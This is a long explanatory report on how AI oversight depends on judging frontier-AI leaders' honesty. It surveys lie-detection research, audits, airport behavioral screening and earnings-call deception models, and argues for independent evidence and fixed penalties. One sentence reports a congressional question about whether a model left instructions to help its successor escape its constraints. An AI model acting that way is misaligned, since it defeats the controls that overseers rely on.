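# Judging AI leaders' honesty: how much oversight depends on it and what could replace it

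## What it means to oversee AI by judging who is honest

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out what AI companies are building, how dangerous it might be and whether the companies keep their promises, and stepping in when something goes wrong. A handful of firms, known as frontier developers, train the most capable systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their overseers include legislators, regulators, the courts, the press and the firms' own boards of directors.

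These overseers learn much of what they know from the companies' leaders, who tell them that a model passed its safety tests, that a security incident was small, or that the company spends heavily on safety research. Often nobody outside the company can confirm such a statement when it is made. The listener then makes an honesty judgment, which means deciding whether to believe a person without independent evidence for or against the statement.

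### What developers know and outsiders don't

Developers know which data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts. Some of this secrecy is justified, for example to protect trade secrets and keep models secure, but it can also hide bad practice, such as training on copyrighted work without a license. Outsiders can't get the information by training their own copy, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

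The companies also run models in-house that are more capable than anything they offer the public, and outsiders see least of these. Once a product is on the market, regulators hear about it from users, researchers and competitors even if the company keeps quiet. They don't have these sources for a model that only employees use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular legal problem that makes this worse. A regulator may be able to demand information only from a company that the law covers, but whether the law covers it can depend on how much computing power went into a model or what the model can do, which the regulator cannot yet demand to know. The paper also notes that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, doesn't require developers to register, so the state has to work out for itself which ones the law covers.

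A company chooses which tests to run, so it can avoid a bad result by not running a test, and then nobody learns what the test would have shown. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, which draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries, treats influence over what research people do as a separate practice from control over who sees the results. The difference matters for judging honesty because the chief executive of a company that never ran the test can truthfully report that the company knows of no problem.

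### Boards, legislators, press and public

A board of directors formally has the best view of a company. It can ask for records, question staff and dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did with Sam Altman in November 2023. But most directors work part-time, and the chief executive and their staff usually decide what goes into the papers that directors read. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors, who check a company against set criteria and give an opinion, share their full reports with the board and publish only a redacted version. Directors would then have at least one account that the chief executive didn't write.

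Congress can compel AI leaders to answer questions, but the members who most want to use that power may not hold it. In August 2026, Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent OpenAI 23 questions with a deadline of 24 August, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. They also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that only the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, could make that happen.

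Legislators can't rely much on the executive branch either. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic let the US Commerce Department test their models before release, but the arrangement is voluntary, and the office that runs it has fewer than 200 staff and no statutory authority, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. The White House has since set up a voluntary process for evaluating advanced models for cyber risks. Officials have refused to disclose much about it, so Congress is struggling to tell how rigorous it is, writes Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*. Legislators can, however, pass laws that force companies to report. The Institute for Law and AI argues for this in the case of serious incidents,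 because companies might otherwise be reluctant to disclose them.

Reporters and the public can't force AI companies to disclose anything. They can use the products, read what the companies publish and watch the interviews, and a reporter can persuade insiders to hand over documents. Someone with a legal claim can get more, because a judge can order a company to produce records, but the sides are still far from equal. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven things that developers and deployers have and the other side lacks: access to the model, data, internal documentation, logs of how the system behaved in use, expertise, computing power, and the tools for analyzing all of it. The internal documentation tends to reveal the most, so companies guard it as highly confidential.

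With so little evidence to judge by, many people have settled on disbelief. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX (the owner of xAI) and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that the industry needed to slow down. Within days, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) described the main barrier to a slowdown as a lack of public trust in the industry and in the safety advocates who come from inside it. Distrusting all of them is also a judgment about honesty, and it can be wrong. If the leaders' warning is true and the public ignores it because of who gave it, that mistake is as serious as believing a lie.

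### Demeanor, track record and evidence

Someone who says "I don't trust him" about an AI executive could mean that the executive looked shifty, has misled people before, or made a claim that doesn't match the facts. People often confuse these three meanings.

Demeanor is how a person looks and sounds while speaking, as distinct from what the person says. A director who believes a chief executive because he stayed calm and looked her in the eye is judging by demeanor. Laboratory experiments on lie detection mostly test this kind of judgment. In the studies reviewed in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), people who watched or heard a stranger make a short statement, with no special aids, sorted lies from truths correctly about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The review left out studies in which the judge already knew the speaker or had systematic aids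 to lie detection, so we can infer little from it about how well a person would do with a file of the speaker's past statements or with the test logs.

A track record shows what a person claimed before, what turned out to be true, and which promises the person kept. There is reason to think it is useful for judging honesty. *Deception detection research*, by the philosopher Peter Graham, describes surveys in several countries in which most people hardly ever lied and a few lied a lot, so it helps to know which kind of person is speaking. But people tend to read too much into a record. Bond and DePaulo observe that people ordinarily assume honest people always act honestly, so one exposed lie marks someone as a liar. Presumably a clean past also makes the next claim look safe. A record can also be faked. Bernard Madoff, who ran a Ponzi scheme worth billions, could point to years of steady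 returns that his own firm had invented. Graham recounts that Madoff's trustworthy manner also fooled professional investigators.

Checking a claim against evidence means looking at the test results, the accounts or the trades rather than judging the speaker. This seems to be how lies are usually discovered. Graham describes a study in which Park and colleagues asked 202 American students to recall a lie they had been told and how they found out. Information from other people accounted for 32% of the discoveries, physical evidence for 18%, confessions for 14% and the liar's behavior for 2%, with most of the rest involving a mixture of methods. The researchers warned against relying on the exact percentages, since neither the students nor the lies were a random sample, but a later study of Spanish police officers and civilians found much the same pattern.

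Evidence also exposes sincere errors, which a judgment of honesty would miss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, and tests before release often fail to predict what it does in real use. If a chief executive says a model is safe, correctly judging that the executive is honest shows only that the executive believes it.

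US courts nonetheless have jurors use demeanor to judge witnesses. Bond and DePaulo quote the 2002 model jury instructions of the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for part of the central United States, which tell jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand" and "manner of testifying". Meanwhile, the courts keep out both lie-detecting technology and experts on deception. The Eighth Circuit's *Manual of Model Civil Jury Instructions* (2023) uses plainer words, "how a witness acted while testifying", and keeps the old phrase in its comments, in text from a 1975 case. The same sentence of the instruction says jurors may also consider whether the witness "said something different at another time" and whether the testimony fits other evidence they believe. The drafting committee doesn't indicate that any of these factors deserves more weight than the others.

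From 2014, one federal trial judge told every jury that shifty eyes, stammering and similar mannerisms are not necessarily signs of lying, and that confident witnesses are not necessarily accurate. The judge writes in *The Changing Science on Memory and Demeanor* (2017) that no lawyer objected. This matters because lawyers find it nearly impossible to overturn a jury's view of a witness on appeal.

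### Why people rely on trust anyway

Relying on leaders' honesty is not all naivety, because checking what companies do takes money, time and skilled people. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a basic outside audit of a frontier developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one lasting months $1 million or more, and continuous checking several million dollars a year. Those are small sums for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training a model, so time and skilled people are probably the tighter limits. An audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems, and Nguyen complains that AI companies lure evaluators away with better pay.

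Rules can't cover every situation either. The best AI systems improve from month to month, while a major law typically takes years. Some governments impose duties when the computing power used to train a model passes a threshold. Developers have since learned to make models more capable by using more computing power when the models answer questions, which the threshold doesn't count. Somebody has to decide what to do in cases the rules don't cover, and everyone else has to rely on that person to some degree. A company's board, for example, has to take some of its chief executive's claims on trust, because if it required proof of everything it would end up running the company itself.

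Trusting people mostly works because most statements are true. But the surveys that support this cover everyday life, where, as Graham notes, most lies are small and serious ones are rare. These surveys are a poor guide to what a leader will say when a product launch or a job depends on it.

### Two questions for any claim

It is hard to judge whether a leader is honest, and knowing may not help overseers much, because a sincere leader can still be wrong. Two other questions are easier to answer, and they apply equally to boardroom remarks, testimony to Congress and interviews.

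A claim may rest on the leader's word, on records the company chose to supply, or on independent evidence, meaning a record, measurement or testimony that the leader neither selected nor controls. For example, a chief executive can assert that a new model cannot help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. The company can publish its own test results, which is better evidence, though the company chose the tests and decided which results to publish. An external evaluator, meaning an outside body that tests models or checks safety claims, can try to get the model to help with such an attack.

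Outside testers may still depend on the company they are testing. At the lowest of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues set out, auditors typically spend a few weeks testing a model and take the company's statements about itself "largely at face value". They would catch a dangerous ability that shows up under standard tests but miss a system that the company never mentioned. One level up, auditors rerun a sample of the company's internal tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Only the top two levels are meant to deal with deliberate deception, and in January 2026 neither was feasible yet. Evaluators also depend on companies to let them in voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", as one interviewee puts it in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep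 up* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators the same access as employees and the freedom to publish without the companies' editorial control, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

**What would have followed if the claim was false?** Perhaps no one had set any consequence in advance. The leader might have lost some reputation, or might have faced legal consequences, such as a perjury charge or damages for breach of contract.

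Independent evidence and penalties fixed in advance work together to deter lying. Suppose a false claim would gain a leader an amount G, the chance of exposure is p, and the leader would lose C if exposed. Leaving conscience aside, the leader can expect to gain by lying whenever G is greater than p × C. If the gain is $100 million and the chance of exposure is one in ten, the loss must exceed $1 billion to deter the lie. If the chance is one in two, a loss of more than $200 million is enough. Independent evidence raises p and a fixed penalty raises C, but if either p or C is zero, raising the other has no effect. Damage to reputation also adds to C, but nobody sets its size in advance. It may be severe for a leader whom everyone believes and close to nothing for one whom the public already distrusts.

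## Experiments on how well people detect lies

Psychologists have studied how well people tell lies from truths since at least 1941, the date of the oldest study in Bond and DePaulo's review. In most of the experiments, researchers ask some people to make a statement, for example about their opinions or something they have just seen. The researchers tell each person whether to lie, so they know which statements are true. They then play recordings of the statements to other people, the judges, who sort them into lies and truths. Usually half of the statements are lies, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

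In a typical experiment, 41 judges each assessed statements by 16 people, and each statement lasted about 52 seconds. Most judges were college students. They usually couldn't ask questions, look anything up or take a few days to decide.

### What the 54% average hides

Bond and DePaulo combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. Judges were right 54% of the time on average, recognizing 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. The gap comes from truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than false. Judges called about 56% of the statements true when only half were.

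Average accuracy varied little across 292 groups of judges, with the middle half scoring between 50% and 58%. The best group reached 73%, but scores that high mostly come from small samples, and the reviewers think random variation is the most likely explanation. Unpublished studies found nearly the same accuracy as published ones, so selective publication doesn't seem to have skewed the results.

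Bond and DePaulo point out that 54% accuracy is a larger effect than most that social psychologists study, when measured against how much judges differ from one another. But a director deciding whether to believe one statement would still have a 46% chance of being wrong.

Bond and DePaulo's second review, in 2008, examined whether some people are unusually good at detecting lies. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, summarize its finding that individuals barely differ in this ability. A board member who has seen through several liars was therefore probably lucky, or knew something besides how the liars looked.

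Experience doesn't help much either. In the 20 direct comparisons covered by the 2006 review, people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors, did no better than ordinary people. Across the wider set of studies, the professionals were somewhat more suspicious, calling 52% of statements true where others called 56% true. But suspicion mostly replaces one kind of error with another, since in studies where participants caught more of the lies, they also tended to disbelieve more of the truths.

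Judges' accuracy depended on what they could see and hear. They were right 50.5% of the time with silent video, which is hardly better than guessing, 53% with sound alone, and 54% with sound and picture together. In experiments that compared the formats directly, people did better with a written transcript than with silent video, and about equally well with a transcript, a sound recording or a full video. Judges also found statements more believable in full video than in a transcript. A legislator who reads the transcript of a hearing can probably judge a witness's honesty as well as one who watches it.

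### Why the signs of lying are weak

People may be bad at detecting lies because they watch for the wrong signs, or because liars give off few signs. People do hold mistaken beliefs about liars. In a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief in 51 of them was that liars avoid eye contact, which they don't.

Hartwig and Bond tested both explanations with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to study how people use clues to judge something they can't observe directly. A doctor does this when inferring cancer from a patient's symptoms. For lies, the clues, which researchers call cues, are features of the speaker's behavior and speech. Hartwig and Bond calculated how strongly each cue correlated with lying and how strongly it correlated with being judged a liar. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

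Liars give somewhat less detail in their statements, with a correlation of −.20 between detail and lying. Judges are right to treat a lack of detail as a sign of lying, but they give it too much weight, since the correlation between detail and being judged a liar is −.37. Eye contact has no correlation with lying and a correlation of only −.15 with being judged a liar, so people rely on it less than they say they do.

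Across the 57 cues that the two psychologists could compare, those that made speakers seem dishonest tended to be the ones that went with lying. On average, though, the cues were linked much more strongly to seeming dishonest (.25) than to lying (.09).

The lens model also splits accuracy into three parts that multiply together. Accuracy here is the correlation between the verdicts and the facts, which is .21:

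.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

- The .36 measures how well the best combination of cues predicts whether someone is lying.
- The .63 measures how closely judges' verdicts follow from the cues.
- The .93 measures how well the judges' way of combining cues matches the best way.

Lies are hard to detect mainly because the cues contain little information. Even if judges were perfectly consistent and combined the cues in the best possible way, their accuracy would rise only to .36. In 249 studies of judgments about other things, the cues predicted the facts with an average correlation of .80, and the judges' accuracy was .56.

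The .93 is the least certain of these numbers, because Hartwig and Bond couldn't measure it. They calculated it from the other three, assuming that errors in predicting lies and errors in predicting verdicts are unrelated. The communication researcher Timothy Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, also objects that cues come in clusters, so a model that treats them as independent may give misleading results. But he is at least as pessimistic about cues as they are. The .36 may also be too high. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to argue that publication bias and small samples have greatly inflated many published estimates of how well cues reveal lies.

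### Truth as the default

In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine theorizes that people miss lies because they believe others unless something triggers suspicion. Without a trigger, it doesn't even occur to them that the speaker might be lying. The theory also holds that people are honest unless they have a reason not to be. Levine thinks believing others by default is mostly good, because most statements are honest and people couldn't communicate if they checked everything. The drawback is that they occasionally believe a liar.

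Several things can trigger suspicion, according to the summary of the theory by Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*. The speaker may have an obvious motive to lie, or may behave the way people expect liars to. The statement may contradict itself or something the listener knows, or a third person may warn the listener. In the standard experiment, the researchers tell the judges that some of the speakers are lying, which is also a trigger. Bond and DePaulo therefore suspect that people are even more trusting in ordinary life than in the laboratory.

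Chris Street's Adaptive Lie Detector account, which Sánchez and colleagues also describe, treats belief as a sensible guess rather than an automatic response. People know that most statements are true, so they lean toward belief when they have nothing better to go on. In an experiment Street and colleagues published in 2016, participants relied more on this general knowledge as the clues in front of them became less informative. Both this account and the theory that belief is automatic predict that people will mostly believe what they hear, but they have different implications for a board. If belief is a guess, warning directors that a chief executive has strong reasons to mislead them should make them more skeptical. If belief is automatic, directors may never consider whether they are being misled, and a fixed routine for checking claims would protect them better than good judgment would.

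Levine also argues in *Deception and Deception Detection* that accuracy is a little above 50% because a few people are terrible liars who give themselves away. In this account, most people lie well, and how honest they seem has nothing to do with whether they are honest. In the 2006 review, judges on average wrongly suspected 39% of truthful statements and caught 47% of lies. If they suspected skilled liars 39% of the time and caught every terrible one, roughly one liar in eight would have to be terrible. Presumably few terrible liars rise to run a large company.

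### Why accuracy depends on the base rate

The base rate is the share of statements that are lies. Because judges do better with truths than with lies, their overall accuracy falls as the base rate rises. Levine and Hee Sun Park proposed calculating overall accuracy by multiplying the accuracy for truths by the share of truths, multiplying the accuracy for lies by the share of lies, and adding the two.

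If people correctly judge 61% of truths and 47% of lies, their overall accuracy would be 54% when half of the statements are lies, about 60% when one in ten is a lie, and 48% when nine in ten are. The familiar 54% therefore depends on an even split that researchers chose. In Bond and DePaulo's data, 343 of the 384 groups of judges judged exactly as many lies as truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes those data using truth-default theory and focuses partly on the effects of this even split.

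Accuracy can be higher when lies are rare, even if people are no better at spotting them. If one statement in ten is a lie, a person who believes everything is right 90% of the time and catches no lies.

A worked example shows how little a verdict from demeanor should change anyone's mind. Suppose a director thinks there is a 10% chance that a chief executive's claim is a lie. The director watches the chief executive make the claim and comes away with the impression that it is a lie. Now imagine 1,000 claims of this kind, 100 of them lies, and a director who judges as well as the average person in the experiments:

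| | Director says "lie" | Director says "honest" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lies | 47 | 53 |
| 900 truths | 351 | 549 |
| Share that are really lies | 12% | 9% |

Judges call 47% of lies and 39% of truths lies. If a director judged 1,000 claims at those rates and 100 were lies, the director would call 398 claims lies, and only 47 of them would be. A verdict of "lie" therefore raises the probability of a lie from 10% to about 12%, and a verdict of "honest" lowers it to about 9%. A board that dismissed its chief executive whenever a director judged a claim to be a lie would be acting on a false alarm about 88% of the time.

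Levine's research on demeanor shows that some people strike nearly everyone as honest and others arouse doubt wherever they go. Directors watching the same person will therefore tend to make the same mistake, so an impression shared by five directors after a meeting wouldn't be much more reliable than one director's.

The 10% is only an illustration, and nobody knows what share of AI executives' claims are lies. Bond and DePaulo point out that the share may also depend on the listeners, since liars who can choose where to lie should prefer places where people trust them.

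### Questions that produce something to check

If liars show few signs, an interviewer can try to make them reveal more, but *Active Deception Detection* reports that merely talking with a speaker or asking questions works about as well as passive watching. Questioning can even mislead an audience. According to Levine, people who see a speaker being questioned believe the speaker more than people who hear the same answers without the questions, but they are no more accurate. Researchers call this the probing effect, and it is relevant to anyone watching a chief executive answer questions at a hearing.

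In *Deception detection and question effects*, Levine (2023) showed 81 South Korean students English-language interviews with Americans. Their accuracy in telling lies from truth ranged from about 30%, much worse than guessing, to 65%, depending on the kind of questions the interviewer had asked.

Experienced interviewers have done far better than that. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*, Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014) used real cheating instead of lies told on instruction. Participants played a trivia game for cash prizes with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers and tempted them to cheat. An expert then interviewed each participant and decided whether the person had cheated.

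In the first experiment, one expert was right in all 33 interviews. But only 12% of the participants, about four people, had cheated, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts close to perfect in determining truth in interrogations* (2014). An interviewer who believed everybody would have been right 88% of the time. The second experiment is stronger evidence, because about 40 of the 89 participants had cheated. Five US federal agents interviewed them without a script, for 3 to 17 minutes each, and judged 87 of them correctly.

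Students who watched recordings of the interviews were right 79% of the time in the first experiment and 94% in the second. They had no special training, so the gain must have come from what the experts got the participants to say.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a boardroom. The agents knew exactly what the participants might have done and when, and who else was in the room. They could also press for a confession. A director questioning a chief executive may not know that a safety test took place, and the chief executive has had time to prepare and may have lawyers to help.

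Interviewers can also hold back evidence, ask for the person's account, and then check whether the account contradicts the evidence. *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (Social Science Space, 2015) reports that accuracy rose to 85% with this method, compared with up to 77% for other expert questioning. A board could do the same by reading the test logs before asking the chief executive how the tests went, but it would have to get the logs from someone else.

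### Judging only by detail

Training programs, including one for US airport screeners, often teach people to watch for many signs of lying at once. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports nine studies in which people were instead told to judge each statement by only one feature, usually how detailed it was.

Some of the statements came from students describing what they had just done on campus. The liars had acted out the theft of an exam and claimed to have spent the time like any other student. People who judged these statements however they liked were right 50–52% of the time. When others rated only how detailed the statements were, their ratings separated lies from truths with 65–67% accuracy. In a later study, people who judged by detail alone were right 66% of the time, compared with 59% for people who also considered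 three other signs.

The researchers also tried the method in live interviews with 23 honest people and 21 liars. Interviewers scored each account from 0 to 10 for detail and believed anyone who scored 6 or more. They correctly classified 91% of the honest people and 67% of the liars. If these rates held for the director in the earlier example, a verdict of "lie" would raise the director's suspicion from 10% to about 45%. Few results from judging behavior or speech alone would raise a director's suspicion that much, but this one comes from only 44 interviews.

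There are good reasons to doubt that the rates would hold for AI leaders. Verschuere and colleagues point out that they told their participants to lie, and that liars with more at stake may add detail to be believed. Their speakers were also describing something that had just happened to them. A chief executive who says that a model is safe is usually not describing a personal memory, and staff can supply as much detail as the executive wants.

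*Arabic within culture forensic interviews* reports another experiment, in which telling observers to look for detail backfired. Native speakers of Arabic watched an interview with a person who was lying or telling the truth. Without special instructions, 43% recognized the liar, compared with 23% of those told to look for detail.

Levine objects in principle to judging honesty by counting details. He lacks visual memory, so he can't describe something he really saw in visual detail, and a judge who relied on detail might take him for a liar. He thinks details are useful for their content, because a listener can check them and consider whether they make sense in the circumstances and fit what else is known.

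### Comparing a statement with outside facts

The simplest way to detect lies better is to know something about the subject. Sánchez and colleagues describe eight experiments by Blair and colleagues in which people were right 57% of the time when they could go only by a speaker's behavior, and 75% of the time when they also had relevant information from outside the statement.

In an experiment by Bond and colleagues, people who saw only the speaker's behavior were 51% accurate at telling lies from truth. Those who also learned what incentive the speaker had to lie or be truthful were 76% accurate, and those who learned only the incentive were 97% accurate. Watching the speaker drew people's attention away from better information and lowered their accuracy by 21 percentage points.

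The 97% score is not a good reason for boards to judge by motive alone. People scored that high only because the incentive in that experiment almost always matched what the speaker did. Outside the laboratory, a chief executive who wants to launch a product has the same reason to call it safe whether it is or not. That motive is a reason to check the claim, but it is little evidence of whether the claim is true. The drop from 97% to 76% is more useful to a board because it suggests that directors should read the evidence and decide what it shows before they meet the chief executive.

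Levine similarly advises interviewers to ignore demeanor, investigate before the interview, ask questions whose answers someone can check, and revisit their judgment when new information comes in. He also argues that agreement with outside facts is normally a better sign of truth than a story's internal consistency, which a well-prepared liar can maintain.

### How people discover lies in daily life

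Outside the laboratory, people mostly discover lies through facts and other people, as the American students did in the survey that Graham describes. Masip and Sánchez later pooled four such studies. Sánchez and colleagues report that 82% of the indicators people mentioned had nothing to do with the liar's behavior, and 17% were behavioral. They also note that a 2020 study by Sánchez and Masip did not find this pattern.

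Surveys that ask people to remember a lie probably favor the memorable ones. To avoid this, Sánchez and colleagues asked Spanish students to fill in a form whenever they thought they had discovered a lie during a ten-week period. Twenty-five students reported 67 lies. They had discovered 61% of the lies without having suspected anything, and 83% of the indicators for those lies were non-behavioral. The most common indicator was physical or other direct evidence, followed by a conflict with something the student already knew. Only 43% of all the lies came to light within ten minutes.

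When students suspected a lie and set out to check it, about a third of the methods they used involved watching the person or trying to provoke a reaction. But the methods they found useful were much more likely to involve facts. People seem to keep looking for signs of lying in behavior even though they usually find the answer another way.

These studies leave out lies that nobody discovered, so they show how people come to believe that someone lied to them but not what share of lies they catch. Nobody confirmed that the 67 lies were lies either, although the students were very confident about them. The omission of undiscovered lies matters a lot for overseers of AI companies. In daily life, evidence turns up by accident, such as a photograph of someone at a party they claimed not to have attended. Evidence about a model that only a company's employees use is much less likely to reach a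 director or a legislator that way.

### Do the results apply to directors and chief executives?

Critics usually object that the experiments tested students judging strangers who had little to lose. Directors may know a chief executive for years, and a chief executive who lies to the board risks their career.

The use of students as judges seems to matter least, since professionals did no better. There is less evidence on familiarity with the speaker. The closest evidence in Bond and DePaulo's main analysis comes from experiments in which judges watched a speaker for a while before judging. In 21 direct comparisons, this raised accuracy from 52% to 56%. It also seems to make people more trusting. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Bond and DePaulo found that judges believed 62% of statements by speakers they had seen before and 55% of statements by speakers they hadn't.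 People who talked with the speaker were also more trusting than onlookers, but were no more accurate in experiments that compared the two groups.

Bond and DePaulo, discussing research outside their main analysis, say that long-term acquaintances also score within a few points of 50% at detecting each other's lies, and that people avoid concluding that someone they know has lied. So years of working with a chief executive are unlikely to teach a director to spot lies in the chief executive's face, and may make the director slower to suspect anything. Those years do give the director past claims and results to compare with new ones, and colleagues to ask, but none of these experiments tested whether this helps.

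More than 40% of the speaker groups in the 2006 review had a special reason to want judges to believe them. Within experiments that varied the motive, lies by motivated speakers were slightly easier to detect, but across all the studies, accuracy was about the same with or without a motive (53.9% and 53.4%). Motivated speakers also looked less honest whether they were lying or not. In silent video, judges believed 54% of the unmotivated speakers and 47% of the motivated ones. An honest chief executive who fears losing the job could therefore look dishonest.

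People who lie in laboratory experiments have much less at stake than a career or a company, but researchers have also studied murderers' lies and deceit in criminal interrogations. Bond and DePaulo say that people judge high-stakes lies about as poorly as they judge other lies.

The two reviewers have a different complaint about the experiments. Researchers made every participant lie, including people who rarely do, and made the judges decide at once without learning what the speakers stood to gain. In real life, a listener can find out about a speaker's habits and motives and wait for more information. This is a good reason to think that a careful board can do better than 54%, though by gathering information rather than watching more closely.

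Some evidence comes from real frauds, where the stakes are high. *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit* describes a survey by Junger and colleagues of people who had lost money to a fraud or nearly done so. Knowing about fraud had protected about half of those who narrowly escaped. The victims said they might have avoided the fraud by looking for more information or paying more attention.

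## Lie detection in practice: airport screening, earnings calls and AI tools

### Watching passengers at US airports

From 2007 to 2017 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had officers watch airline passengers for signs of stress, fear and deception, in a program called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). The program had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports by 2012 and had cost about $900 million by 2013.

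The officers worked in pairs. They watched the security line, chatted briefly with passengers and gave them points for behavior and appearance from a list of 94 signs. TSA estimated that an officer needed less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger. If the points passed a threshold, the officers searched the passenger and their bags while making casual conversation and looking for more signs. If the points passed a higher threshold, or the search turned up something like a forged document, they called the police.

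The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) found no good evidence that these signs could identify dangerous passengers. The auditors cited the research behind the 54% figure. They also interviewed 25 officers, 21 of whom said that officers could interpret certain behaviors differently. The number of passengers an officer picked out ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours of work.

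Over two years at 49 airports, officers picked out about 61,000 passengers for a search and referred about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of the people searched. The recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, drugs and undeclared currency. TSA officials couldn't say whether any case was linked to terrorism, because other agencies rarely told them how investigations ended.

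The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, had better news in a study it commissioned and published in 2011. Its contractor found that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a "high-risk" passenger, such as one who carried a forged document or ended up under arrest. GAO thought that the comparison was unfair in several ways:

- Officers knew which passengers were random picks, so they may have searched them less carefully.
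- Passengers picked for their behavior began the search with points already against them, while random picks began at or near zero. The first group was therefore more likely to reach the threshold for calling the police, and nobody gets arrested without meeting the police.
- Some officers didn't pick at random. At one airport they called out whatever number came to mind and chose the passenger at that place in line.

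GAO also reanalyzed the contractor's data on 41 of the signs, though it considered the data unreliable. The contractor had reported that 14 signs were more common among high-risk passengers. GAO found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were less common among high-risk passengers on at least one measure.

DHS rejected GAO's advice to limit the program's funding. It argued that GAO's statistical methods introduced errors, that the published research didn't reflect conditions at airports, and that SPOT looked for fear and stress rather than lies. GAO replied that it had first repeated the contractor's analysis using the same methods, and that the research included high-stakes cases such as police interviews with an accused murderer. DHS was right that airports differ from laboratories, but that was a reason for TSA to test the method at airports before using it nationwide, which it hadn't done.

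In 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from TSA until the agency reported its evidence. TSA shortened the list to 36 signs and in 2017 gave GAO 178 sources to support them. GAO concluded that 175 contained no valid evidence for any of the signs and that the other three supported only eight. TSA ended the program that fiscal year and moved about 2,660 officers to ordinary screening.

GAO also described a 2010 study of a similar program in another country. Security staff there were more likely to question passengers picked for their behavior than passengers picked at random, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers picked for their behavior with people of similar physical appearance. The staff had apparently reacted to passengers' appearance rather than their behavior. Tools for judging executives have a similar problem.

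### Counting executives' words

In an earnings call, a company's leaders present the quarter's results and answer analysts' questions. *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2012) used 29,663 transcripts of calls by US companies between September 2003 and May 2007 to test whether the words of chief executives and chief financial officers reveal false accounts.

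The two researchers couldn't know who had lied, so they relied on restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. If a company later restated a quarter's results, they labeled what its executives said on that quarter's call as deceptive. Many restatements only fix innocent mistakes, so they tried four increasingly strict labels. The loosest required a sign of trouble, such as a late filing or a change of auditor. The strictest required the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to have accused the company or its executives of fraud or a material misstatement. All four labels rest on the assumption that the executives knew the accounts were wrong.

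Executives on the deceptive calls appealed more often to common knowledge, with phrases like "you know" and "everybody knows". They used fewer mildly positive words and mentioned shareholder value less, perhaps because shareholders could quote such remarks in a lawsuit. Deceptive chief executives also used more words like "fantastic" and fewer words expressing anxiety, while deceptive financial officers used more negations. These signals are weak in any single call. The odds of deception roughly double when a chief executive uses 29 more phrases like "you know", and the median call contains about three.

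The researchers report that their models beat a random guess by 6–16%. This means that, given a random pair of calls, one deceptive and one truthful, the models would rate the deceptive one as more suspicious about 57% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It doesn't mean that the models were right 6–16% more often.

Calling every executive honest would be right about 90% of the time, because most weren't deceptive under any of the labels. The table shows the results for chief executives when the model flags roughly the most suspicious tenth of calls.

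| Label | Calls with the label | Accuracy of calling everyone honest | Model's accuracy | Flagged calls with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement with a sign of trouble | 13.6% | 86.4% | 80.2% | 19.3% |
| Serious accounting issue or irregularity | 9.5% | 90.5% | 83.6% | 15.7% |
| Irregularity, such as a fraud investigation | 7.9% | 92.1% | 85.1% | 15.1% |
| Regulator's accusation | 1.6% | 98.4% | 89.0% | 3.9% |

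The model is less accurate than blanket trust in every case, but blanket trust catches no deception, so the last column is a better test of whether the model is useful. Under the strictest label, a flag raises the chance of deception from 1.6% to 3.9%, and the flagged calls include about a quarter of the deceptive ones. That could help a regulator choose which of several thousand companies to examine first, but it would be little use to a board with one chief executive, because about 96 of every 100 flags would be false alarms.

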